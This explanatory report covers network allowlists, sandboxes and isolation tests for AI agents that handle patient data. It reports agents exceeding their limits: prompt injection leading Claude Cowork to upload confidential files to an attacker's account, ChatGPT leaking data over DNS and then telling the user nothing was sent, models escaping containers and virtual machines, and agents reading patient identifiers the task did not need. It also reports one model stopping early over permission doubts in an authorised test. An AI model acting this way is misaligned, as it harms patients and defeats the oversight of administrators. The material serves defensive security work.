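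## Vulnerability reports: network allowlists

An agent in the physiotherapy study needs at least one network connection so that the agent program can contact its model. Administrators usually control such connections with an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and blocks all others. Researchers have reported ways to get data past the network controls of products from Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS, and the vendors have since fixed the faults described here.

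### How a proxy enforces the list

An allowlist works only if programs can't go around it. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route to the network. On Linux, they run in a separate network space with no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system blocks all connections except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the user's computer but outside the sandbox.

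Suppose a command needs a file from a website that publishes diagnosis codes. The command requests a connection to the site's host name through the proxy, which checks the name against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its IP address. It refuses the connection if the name resolves only to a local address, such as one on the user's machine. Otherwise, it connects to the site and relays data in both directions.

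Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. Anthropic's workaround is to take commands that need the database out of the sandbox, which removes all their file and network limits. For an agent that handles patient records, a broker would be much safer.

Most web traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it by default. The proxy therefore has very little information about each request.

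| Fact about the request | Available to a proxy that doesn't decrypt? |
|---|---|
| Host name | Yes, as the command states it |
| Time and amount of data | Yes |
| Page or function requested | No |
| Whether the request retrieves or sends data | No |
| Account that receives the data | No |
| Content | No |
| Purpose | No, and decryption wouldn't reveal it reliably |

The proxy relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one, because the proxy doesn't check the encrypted part of the request.

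The allowlist also covers less than an administrator might expect. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The agent's own tool for fetching web pages follows separate rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission, which is weak protection when users approve nearly everything. Administrators can change these defaults so that Claude Code blocks unlisted hosts and won't start without the sandbox. They can also run the whole agent in a container, which puts its web tool behind the same boundary as its shell commands.

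### The Claude Cowork file uploads

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through the product's allowlist. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI suppliers and so benefits from publicity about such faults, but Anthropic later confirmed this one.

In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a document that looked like instructions for analysing them. The document also contained hidden text and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the hidden text and used the key to send a loan estimate to Anthropic's file storage service. The estimate, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve any step.

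Cowork's network rules blocked nearly every outside address but allowed Anthropic's API, the service that programs use to reach Claude, because the product couldn't work without it. The allowlist proxy checked the host name, found it on the list and relayed the file. It could not distinguish the user's account from the attacker's. The proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, though Anthropic calls the proxy itself the part that failed.

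The same fault would be serious for a hospital even if it had a suitable contract with its model provider. The contract would cover records the hospital sends through its own account. A file sent to a stranger's account goes to the same company's servers, but the stranger can open it.

According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic warned Cowork users to keep sensitive files out of the product and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor, quoting the software developer Simon Willison, objected that it is unreasonable to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions. The objection is a good one, since the text in the demonstration was practically invisible to the user.

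PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account, although PromptArmor considers that model more resistant to hidden instructions. Both tests show that the leak was possible, but PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts failed or identify any customer who lost files.

### How Anthropic repaired Cowork

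TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's later account, the fix was a new proxy inside the machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects any request that uses an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

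Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program. The attacker's key was valid, and the information showing that the key didn't belong to the session was available only in the virtual machine.

A program that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy running there. Accomplish AI's report on shared files treated that as a realistic risk. Cowork's newer cloud sessions have a sturdier arrangement, because they send traffic through a proxy that the sandbox can't alter.

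Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function available at that domain. Administrators reviewing an entry should therefore ask what a stranger could do with the service, such as open a free account and receive files. Anthropic's documentation gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to allow leaks.

An allowlist still blocks the simplest leaks. In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise, for example, the agent sent access keys to an outside address that a strict allowlist would have blocked.

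### Two faults in Claude Code's filter

Claude Code's network filter had two bugs that could make even a well-chosen allowlist ineffective. Anthropic introduced the sandbox on October 20, 2025. Its announcement, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), said that even a successful prompt injection would be fully isolated.

An administrator who wants to block all network access might reasonably leave the list of allowed domains empty. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code's sandbox instead allowed all outbound traffic under this setting. The fault was in sandbox-runtime, an open-source component on which the sandbox depends. Anthropic released a fix on November 26, after the strictest setting had given no network protection for 37 days. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), published on December 4, lists version 0.0.16 of the component as the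 fixed version.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the fault's severity at 1.8 out of 10. That score is a poor guide for organisations with regulated data, which are probably more likely than most to choose an empty allowlist.

The remedy is to block everything when the list is empty or missing. OpenAI documents this behaviour for the network proxy in Codex, but its *Agent approvals & security* describes the proxy as a separate feature that is off by default. If an administrator turns on network access for local commands without turning on the proxy, those commands can connect anywhere.

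The other fault was in how Claude Code read host names. The filter approved a name because its ending matched an allowed domain, but the operating system stopped reading before that ending and connected to a different host. To exploit this, an attacker would first have needed to run code in the sandbox, for example through prompt injection. A safer filter would reject any name containing characters that host names can't include, then pass the checked name, rather than the original text, to the code that makes the connection.

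Researcher Aonan Guan, who reported the host name fault, told SecurityWeek that it lasted from the sandbox's release until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic says it published the fix in the component's code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Either way, the fault was present for more than five months.

### The dispute over disclosure

Guan reported the host name fault on April 3, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. Guan complains that Anthropic didn't mention the fault in its release notes or assign it a public vulnerability number. The empty-list fault did get a number, but it was listed under sandbox-runtime, which Guan says most Claude Code users have never heard of. Anthropic says its security team had found and fixed the host name fault before Guan reported it.

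Anthropic's dates explain why it treated the report as a duplicate, but they don't address the complaint about notifying customers. An update can fix a fault without customers learning that the network limits had failed. If a hospital had used the affected versions near patient records, it would need to know the dates of the fault to decide which logs to examine and whether it had a breach to report. The person responsible for those decisions is unlikely to see a change in a public code repository.

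After each update, administrators can test for obvious filter faults by checking that the agent can reach a listed host, can't reach an unlisted one, and can't reach either when the list is empty. These tests would have found the empty-list fault but probably not the host name fault, which appeared only with specially constructed names.

### Leaks through name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numerical address that matches the site's name. The lookup contains that name and may pass through several servers before it reaches one run by the domain's owner. A program can therefore put data in the name, and the domain's owner receives it even if the sandbox blocks the connection itself. This is a covert channel in Lampson's terms, because lookups are meant to find addresses, not to deliver messages.

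Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in two hosted code environments that were supposed to have little or no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Direct connections failed there, but DNS lookups still worked.

The researchers built a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results containing a patient's name, then described symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no approval request, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, it said no. A user therefore can't check for a leak by asking the model, because it may have no information about the channel.

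OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, before Check Point published its findings on March 30. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the channel maliciously.

AWS took longer to close a similar channel in AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated, with no external access. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives the following timeline.

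| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that public lookups still work |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix because of "other factors" |
| December 23 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS argued publicly that the service was working as intended, because code in Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach Amazon S3. That need explains why some lookups had to work, but not why the environment could look up any name on the internet. The original description was also wrong, even if the service worked as intended. AWS closed the channel a month after publication, which suggests that a narrower design was practical.

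AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access". Customers who want a private network can choose VPC mode, which connects the environment to their own section of Amazon's network and lets them control DNS lookups. AWS's automatic check for a private network setting, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks Sandbox mode as non-compliant.

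Each lookup in BeyondTrust's demonstration carried at most 60 characters of output. If a claim takes up 200 characters, 200 claims would need at least 667 lookups, and 60,000 claims would need at least 200,000. An administrator who monitors lookups would probably notice 200,000 of them. But one patient's name and diagnosis might fit into one or two lookups, so monitoring can't replace blocking.

Restricting access to records also helps. BeyondTrust found that a default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the S3 storage and every stored secret in the customer's account. The same channel would have exposed far less if the role had been limited to one folder of masked claims.

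A more secure design lets only the proxy look up domain names, and only after they pass the allowlist. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way. Hospital staff can test other products by having code in the environment look up an invented name under a domain the hospital owns, then checking whether the domain's DNS server received the request.

### No network access for the agent's commands

Blocking all network access is the simplest remedy, if the block includes DNS lookups. Codex's cloud service does most of its downloading in a set-up phase before the agent starts, when it can also use any secrets the customer has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets, and by default the agent's commands run offline.

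This suits the physiotherapy study well because the claims and billing codes are already in mounted folders and staff can install the analysis programs during set-up. The main drawback is that the agent can't download a missing program later.

If the agent needs a network connection, administrators can limit what it does with each permitted destination. These limits reduce the risk but do not remove it, because Anthropic warns that any setup with network egress can still leak data the agent can read.

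### One program for each destination

NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that permits a connection only if the program and the destination appear in the same rule.

Such a rule could have stopped PromptArmor's demonstration, in which Claude uploaded the file with a general-purpose transfer program. An administrator could have allowed only the agent program to contact Anthropic's API. But the rule doesn't identify the account that receives the data, so a version-control program allowed to contact GitHub could still send files to a stranger's project there. The rule is also weak if it permits a general-purpose language such as Python, because any Python script could then use the connection.

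### Rules for paths and methods

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check a request's path (which part of a service it uses) and method (what kind of request it is). OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that customers can use to restrict Codex to three methods that normally only retrieve information. This restriction would block an ordinary file upload.

Restricting HTTP methods doesn't work for a model's API, because the agent has to send prompts. A path rule could allow prompts and refuse file uploads. However, even a request that only retrieves a page can carry data in its web address, so these rules are most useful for services that the organisation controls.

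The proxy can't apply either kind of rule to traffic it can't read. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that Codex's read-only mode turns off one type of tunnel because the proxy can't check whether encrypted requests inside it only retrieve data.

A proxy that decrypts traffic handles patient data in readable form, and its logs may become another store of regulated data. Claude Code customers who want to inspect content must supply their own proxy. That proxy must also enforce the allowlist, because Claude Code stops applying its domain lists to traffic sent there.

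### Tokens tied to one customer

The Cowork repair shows how a proxy can control which account receives data. Anthropic uses a similar method for Git when Claude Code runs on the web. The sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the request targets the permitted branch, and then adds the real GitHub token.

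This is the most direct protection against uploads to an attacker's account, but someone has to write and maintain a check for each service. Hiding a customer's credentials behind placeholders stops an attacker from stealing the customer's key, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a key that the attacker supplies.

### Internal mirrors

An internal mirror is a copy of a public service, such as a software library, on the organisation's own network. The agent can install approved programs from it without contacting the public version.

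However, the agent can attack the mirror itself. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* reports GitLab's analysis of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which the agent got out through a vulnerable package proxy on the allowlist. A mirror is safer if staff load packages on a schedule and the server can't forward the agent's requests to the internet. Staff also have to keep the mirror patched.

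| Remedy | Would it have blocked the Cowork upload? | What could still leak data |
|---|---|---|
| No network for commands | Yes | Prompts that the agent program sends to the model |
| One program for each destination | Yes, if only the agent program could reach the API | Misuse of a permitted program |
| Path and method rules | Yes, if they refused file uploads | Data inside permitted requests |
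| Tokens tied to the session | Yes | Data sent to or stored in the customer's own account |
| Internal mirror | No, because Cowork still needed Anthropic's API | A fault in the mirror |

Logging complements these controls but doesn't replace them. OpenShell logs each refused connection with the destination, program and reason, but a leak through a permitted service may produce no refusal. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions mislead an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

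### An allowlist for a health-data container

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to compare clinical notes with billing codes for 2,000 denied claims. A developer proposes six allowlist entries. Several allow much more network access than the task needs, though all six look reasonable.

| Proposed entry | What it would permit | Safer replacement | What the replacement would still permit |
|---|---|---|---|
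| The hosted model's API | Prompts, and possibly uploads to any account with the provider | The same API through a proxy that requires the hospital's token and refuses file uploads | Any record the agent reads can reach the provider in a prompt |
| A copy of the billing database | Reading every patient the account can open | A broker that returns only the 2,000 claims | Reading all 2,000 claims |
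| A public software library | Downloading harmful programs, or putting data in requested addresses | An internal mirror of approved programs | Attacks on the mirror, and data in its request logs |
| github.com | Sending files to a stranger's account | A read-only copy of the one project the study needs | No network access |
| Amazon S3 | Writing to storage outside the hospital | One hospital storage area for results | Showing patient data to staff who can open that area |
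| A website for searching diagnosis codes | Putting patient details in search terms | A downloaded code list in a read-only folder | No network access |

The hospital can shorten the list further, to just the model's API. If staff install the programs during set-up, the agent doesn't need the mirror. If they also export the 2,000 claims to a read-only folder and collect the results from an output folder, it doesn't need the broker or the storage area.

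By comparison, OpenAI's preset list for common software dependencies contains 71 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. The list is convenient for programmers who need to install many different packages, but OpenAI advises customers to allow only the domains they need. A hospital that chose it for this container would have 71 extra entries to review, several of them for services where anyone can open an account.

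The remaining entry would still let the agent send all 2,000 clinical notes to the model provider. The hospital could have its scripts return only totals to the model, but the agent has to read at least some notes to judge whether the codes match. The hospital would have to run the model itself to remove the entry.

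## Controlled tests of isolation and of agents working inside it

The published faults in Claude Cowork, Claude Code and ChatGPT show that particular boundaries failed. They don't show how often an agent would get through a boundary, or what it would do with records it is allowed to open. Researchers can measure both by giving agents invented records or planted secrets, repeating each task many times and counting the failures.

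### Breaking out of a container

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In each of the benchmark's 18 tasks, a model inside a container tries to read a file on the machine outside the container. The researchers run everything inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still shouldn't reach their own computers.

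Each model attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in about half of their attempts, while two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 18% and 16%. The models did best on the easier tasks, and at first none of them solved a task at the two hardest difficulty levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. In 92% of its failed attempts, it stopped before using its full text allowance, and its output often questioned whether it had permission. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as a lack of skill.

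The results changed between Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries, though with a text allowance 40 times as large. It failed 14 individual attempts, and in all 14 the test environment had stopped responding. If it made the usual 90 attempts (five at each of 18 tasks), it succeeded in about 84% of them. In a real deployment, a crash would end the agent's session and probably alert staff.

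These rates don't apply directly to a hospital's container, because the researchers planted a known weakness in every task. Eight of the 18 tasks used configuration mistakes, and the other ten used software faults that had been public since 2024 or earlier. A container with tight settings and current updates should have none of these weaknesses, and the benchmark doesn't include one. The researchers also told the models to escape, assured them they had permission, and ran no monitoring that might have caught them.

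However, configuration mistakes are easy to make. During development, the models found four unplanned ways out, which the researchers had to close. A hospital's IT department, which has less practice at this, shouldn't assume that its own containers are free of similar openings.

Virtual machines provide stronger isolation than containers, but Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 an agent told to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on one tester's computer did so three times, by the tester's count. The agent failed against a product designed to expose less to attack.

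### Why Anthropic's components held

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the standard isolation components in its products (hypervisors, container runtimes and the filters that limit which requests a program can make to the kernel) had held, but the software it had built around them had failed. This report and the benchmark can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

Part of the explanation is that components can fail separately from the way people set them up. Anthropic's failures included a proxy that allowed uploads to a stranger's account and a program that read project settings too early. The eight configuration mistakes in the benchmark are similar, because the container software did what its settings allowed. The ten older software faults, however, were failures in standard components. Developers have since fixed those faults, so a standard component is dependable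 only if somebody keeps it up to date.

The agents also had different goals. Every session in the benchmark involved a determined attempt to escape, but few Claude sessions do, since most users want help with a document or a program. Anthropic's statement summarises its experience with its own products up to May 2026 and doesn't give a failure rate for agents that were trying to escape.

For an ordinary billing agent, the most likely weak points are therefore a mount that exposes too many files, an unnecessary permission or a custom proxy. An administrator should check those first. But an agent that reads documents from strangers could receive an instruction to attack its own container, so the administrator should also prepare for the agent to escape by keeping patient records and passwords off the host, installing updates quickly and investigating crashes.

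### Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers containers too weak as the only boundary. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its earlier guidance, separation between programs that share a kernel is generally not a strong security boundary by itself. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

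The NCSC published interim advice on agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards in a model or agent program. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a robust sandbox and access only to what the task requires. It also recommends separating the agent, its supporting systems and the model where possible, and warns that an agent might find a weakness in its sandbox and escape.

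The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from an agent that can contact anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a local model. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware.

A hospital whose allowlist contains only a hosted model would fall short of the highest network level, even with a perfect proxy. The scales are useful for describing how strict an arrangement is, but neither magazine reports measured leak rates for the levels, so a hospital can't tell how much safety it would gain by moving up one.

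### A comparison with an unprotected machine

In *AgentBay*, Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) compared an isolated environment with an ordinary Linux computer by trying the same two attacks in both. AgentBay is an Alibaba Cloud service that gives each agent session its own virtual machine and blocks network connections by default.

In one attack, the agent ran a command to delete everything and tried to read the host's credentials. This damaged the ordinary computer and exposed its credentials, but in AgentBay the deletion affected only the session's own files and the agent found no host credentials. In the other attack, a hostile web page tried to collect access tokens and send them to an outside server. The ordinary computer sent the data, while AgentBay blocked the connection.

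The results are what we would expect from the design, but they are weak evidence. Piao and colleagues work for the vendor and don't report how many times they ran either attack. They also describe the evaluation as "with hypothetical data" in their list of contributions, so it is unclear how much they measured.

The results also can't show how much each safeguard contributed, because the test introduced AgentBay's separate virtual machine, stricter network rules and lack of host credentials together. The attack used a destination that AgentBay already blocked. Sending data through a permitted service, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork, would be a harder test.

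### What stronger isolation costs

Piao and colleagues also tested an agent on 14 easy web tasks, both on a physical machine and in AgentBay. It completed five on the physical machine and six in AgentBay. The one-task difference could easily be chance, though they take it as proof that AgentBay suits agents better. The similar scores suggest that isolation didn't greatly reduce the agent's usefulness on simple web tasks.

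Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of Airlock, a much stricter design that puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor applies the file and network rules, holds the credentials and keeps the log. Processor features protect each virtual machine's memory from the other and from the host.

In this design, an agent that takes complete control of its own virtual machine can't change the rules, read the stored credentials or alter the log. Claude Cowork's repaired proxy lacked this separation because it ran in the same virtual machine as the agent's code. Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of a service that the rules permit, so an agent could still send patient records to an approved address.

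The researchers ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without Airlock. With Airlock, the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Work on the local machine slowed by 34%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Network transfers between the two virtual machines ran at half their normal speed or less, which would matter more for an agent that moves large medical images than for one that reads claims.

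Making the log tamper-evident raised the average to 95.0 seconds per task. For a batch of 200 claims at one task each, the full design would add about 31 minutes to a run of roughly 4 hours and 46 minutes, a delay that a hospital could easily accept for overnight work.

The prototype ran on a small development board that imitates processors not yet available at the time, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect the finished hardware to be faster. They tested speed but not leakage, so their argument that Airlock contains a hostile agent is based on its design.

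### Access to identifiers that the task doesn't need

Even a perfect container would let an agent misuse the records inside it. Lee and colleagues' November 2026 test of patient identifiers provides the most detailed evidence of how often this happens. They varied the policies given to the model as written instructions. The test had no container or other technical barrier, and the identifier tool answered every request.

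The team created 100 synthetic patients and nine tasks. Five tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed only clinical data. The other four needed an identifier, for example to confirm a date of birth. The researchers combined these tasks with four sets of system instructions and up to seven ways of wording the request, which made 22,000 trials. They ran this full set five times, with different phrasings, for each of three models and once for each of the other two, for a total of 374,000 trials.

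In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call. It then wrote its answer from the results and could not call any more tools. The planted strings showed whether the answer revealed a look-up.

The table covers three of the four sets of instructions. These three ranged from no privacy policy to a strict one based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. The table omits the remaining set, which told the model to gather everything it could with every tool.

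| Model | Trials with an unnecessary identifier look-up | Trials where the look-up left no trace in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

When instructed to gather everything, GPT-5.5 looked up identifiers in 20.9% of trials, but Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The difference may not hold exactly under other conditions, because these two models each completed only one set of trials and reasoning settings differed between models.

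When the request was plain and the instructions included a privacy policy, none of the models made a hidden look-up, meaning an unnecessary one that did not appear in its answer. Under the strictest policy, hidden look-ups occurred only after requests that told the model to ignore the rules or falsely claimed approval. A written policy may therefore be enough for routine requests from honest staff, but it is much weaker against someone who tries to override it or lies about having approval.

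Another model graded the answers' clinical quality on a four-point scale, and those written after an unnecessary look-up scored about the same overall as the others. This comparison is fairly rough, because two grading models agreed only moderately, but it gives a hospital no reason to leave the identifier tool switched on for these tasks.

The tool returned ten identifiers at a time, including the patient's name, address and social security number, so an agent that needed only a date of birth also received the other nine. A hospital could reduce this exposure by giving the agent a separate tool for each field. Clinical notes are harder to restrict because they often contain names, and the study didn't test them. The researchers also didn't test instructions hidden in the records, so the false claims of approval always came from the user.

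### A check before each access

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a separate check could prevent unnecessary look-ups. They used 5,188 identifier requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 came from tasks that needed no identifiers and 3,832 from tasks that did. The check could use the user's request, the policy and the agent's reasoning, but it never received the identifiers.

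| Who or what checked the request | Unnecessary requests allowed | Necessary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that made it | 12 of 1,356 | 48 of 3,832 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 1,356 | 22 of 3,832 |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 of 1,356 | 0 of 3,832 |

Without a check, 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers contained a hidden look-up. Any of the three checks cut the rate to 0.02% or less. All 12 requests that DeepSeek wrongly allowed came from trials in which the user had told it to ignore privacy rules, so the same kind of instruction could mislead both the agent and its check when one model did both jobs.

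The benefit in practice would probably be smaller. The researchers labeled the tasks using a test of necessity, then gave the checking models the same test. The fixed rule applied those labels directly, so it was bound to score perfectly. A hospital would have to write its own rules and would sometimes disagree about what a task needs. The researchers also tested the checks on only one model's requests.

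The fixed rule has the same effect as withholding the identifier tool from tasks that don't need it. It is cheap and predictable, and it doesn't send the request to another company. A checking model is more useful for free-form requests. With either, staff need a logged way to override a wrong refusal, or they may look for a way around the check.

### Harmful instructions from a trusted user

In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise, the harmful instruction came from a trusted employee, and Claude sent out the access keys in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate applies only to that prompt and can't be generalized to other phishing attempts.

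Anthropic believes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. The argument from the design is convincing, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the 25 runs with such limits in place.

The exercise also showed that test material needs careful handling. When staff discussed the working prompt on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read those messages. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

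### One success in 1,000 hostile documents

Models resist hidden instructions much better than they resisted that prompt. Anthropic reports a 0.1% success rate for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That is a very good result for any one document, but an agent that processes a hospital's incoming mail may read thousands of documents.

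The expected number of successful attacks is the number of hostile documents multiplied by the success rate. With 1,000 hostile documents and a success rate of 0.1%, the expected number is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A hospital that receives 100,000 documents a year would receive 1,000 hostile ones if 1% of them were hostile.

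Real attacks may not be independent. If each attempt had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, but Anthropic's figure for 100 adaptive attempts is 5% to 6%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% would give about 5.8%. Some targets may also have resisted every attempt. A hospital can use the calculation to judge the rough size of the risk, but it shouldn't treat the result as a forecast.

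Filters on the agent's actions have similar limits. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to decide which commands can run without asking the user. It lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond the user's request and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

### Comparing the two kinds of defence

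Defences in the model, such as training, written policies and filters, make a harmful action less likely, while defences in the environment limit the damage if one happens. The insurer with 3 million claims is an example of how the two combine. Suppose its agent reads 1,000 hostile documents, and every successful attack discloses every claim the agent can reach.

| Success rate per document | Claims the agent can reach | Expected successes | Expected disclosures, at worst |
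|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 million | 1 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 3 million | 0.1 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 200, masked | 1 | 200 |

A model ten times as resistant would cut the expected loss to a tenth. Limiting the agent to the past year's physiotherapy claims would cut it to a fiftieth, and the insurer can do that today by changing the permissions on a database account. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker might get only a few claims before someone noticed or a network rule blocked the rest.

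The two kinds of defence also fail differently. A model that resists 99.9% of attacks fails occasionally, depending on how the attack is worded. An environment with a wrong setting can fail every time until somebody fixes it, as Claude Code's network filter did for 37 days when administrators left the allowlist empty. Staff can find many of these faults with a simple test, such as trying to reach a blocked address, but they would need thousands of trials to find a 0.1% weakness in a model.

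Defences in the environment are also less precise. If an agent has permission to read a patient's address, a container can't determine whether the agent needs it. A well-trained model often can, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the identifier tests. Anthropic recommends designing the environment first and then improving the model's behaviour within it. The evidence supports that order for regulated data, since the insurer can decide exactly which claims to supply but can't be sure how a model will respond to every document.

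### The missing experiment

None of these tests measures how much isolation reduces leaks of regulated data. Marchand and colleagues measured escapes, but their test included no patient records. Lee and colleagues used realistic records but varied only the written instructions. Piao and colleagues came closest by running the same attacks with and without isolation, but they did not use a regulated workload or report the number of trials.

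A better experiment would give one agent the same job in several environments and count the data that left each one. The agent could study refused physiotherapy claims, using 60,000 synthetic claims that each contain a unique phrase. An open-weight model would be best because the researchers could run the same model on a provider's servers or locally.

| Environment | Permitted network connections | Where the model runs | Claims supplied |
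|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Any | Provider | 60,000 |
| Container | Any | Provider | 60,000 |
| Container | Model provider only | Provider | 60,000 |
| Container | None | Locally, inside the container | 60,000 |
| Container | Model provider only | Provider | 200 |

The researchers could then estimate the effect of each change separately by comparing pairs of rows. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in the container, and rows 2 and 3 differ only in the network rules. Comparing rows 3 and 4 shows the effect of moving the model inside the boundary, and comparing rows 3 and 5 shows the effect of supplying fewer claims.

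Some runs should use only harmless claims, while others should include notes with hidden instructions. The researchers would need to search for the planted phrases in prompts, other network traffic, output files and logs, as well as in the final answer. They should count prompts to the approved provider separately from exfiltration. They should also record how often the agent finished the job, since an agent could avoid leaking data simply by not doing the work.

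About 300 runs in each environment would usually be enough to detect a fall in the leak rate from 5% to 1%. Rarer leaks would require many more runs. If 300 runs produced no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a leak. Running 3,000 tests in each of the five environments would cost about $15,000, assuming a dollar a run, which is a rough guess based on the container benchmark.

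Judging from the design, the container alone would probably make little difference to how many claims leave the environment, because the setup in the second row still permits any connection. The network rules and the number of claims supplied should matter much more. If the experiment showed otherwise, hospitals and insurers would have good reason to change what they spend their security budgets on.

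## Records from deployed systems

Until somebody runs that experiment, records from systems already in use are the closest substitute. They are patchy because vendors choose which usage figures to publish, and organisations that leak data rarely explain how unless they have to.

### What Claude Code's usage figures measure

The 93% approval rate and the 84% fall in permission requests after Claude Code gained its sandbox both come from real sessions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many users or sessions either figure covers.

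Neither figure measures leaks. Approving 93% of requests would be sensible if at least 93% of them were harmless. To find out, somebody would have to review a sample and judge which requests users should have refused. Anthropic's observation that users paid less attention as requests accumulated is better evidence of a problem than the approval rate.

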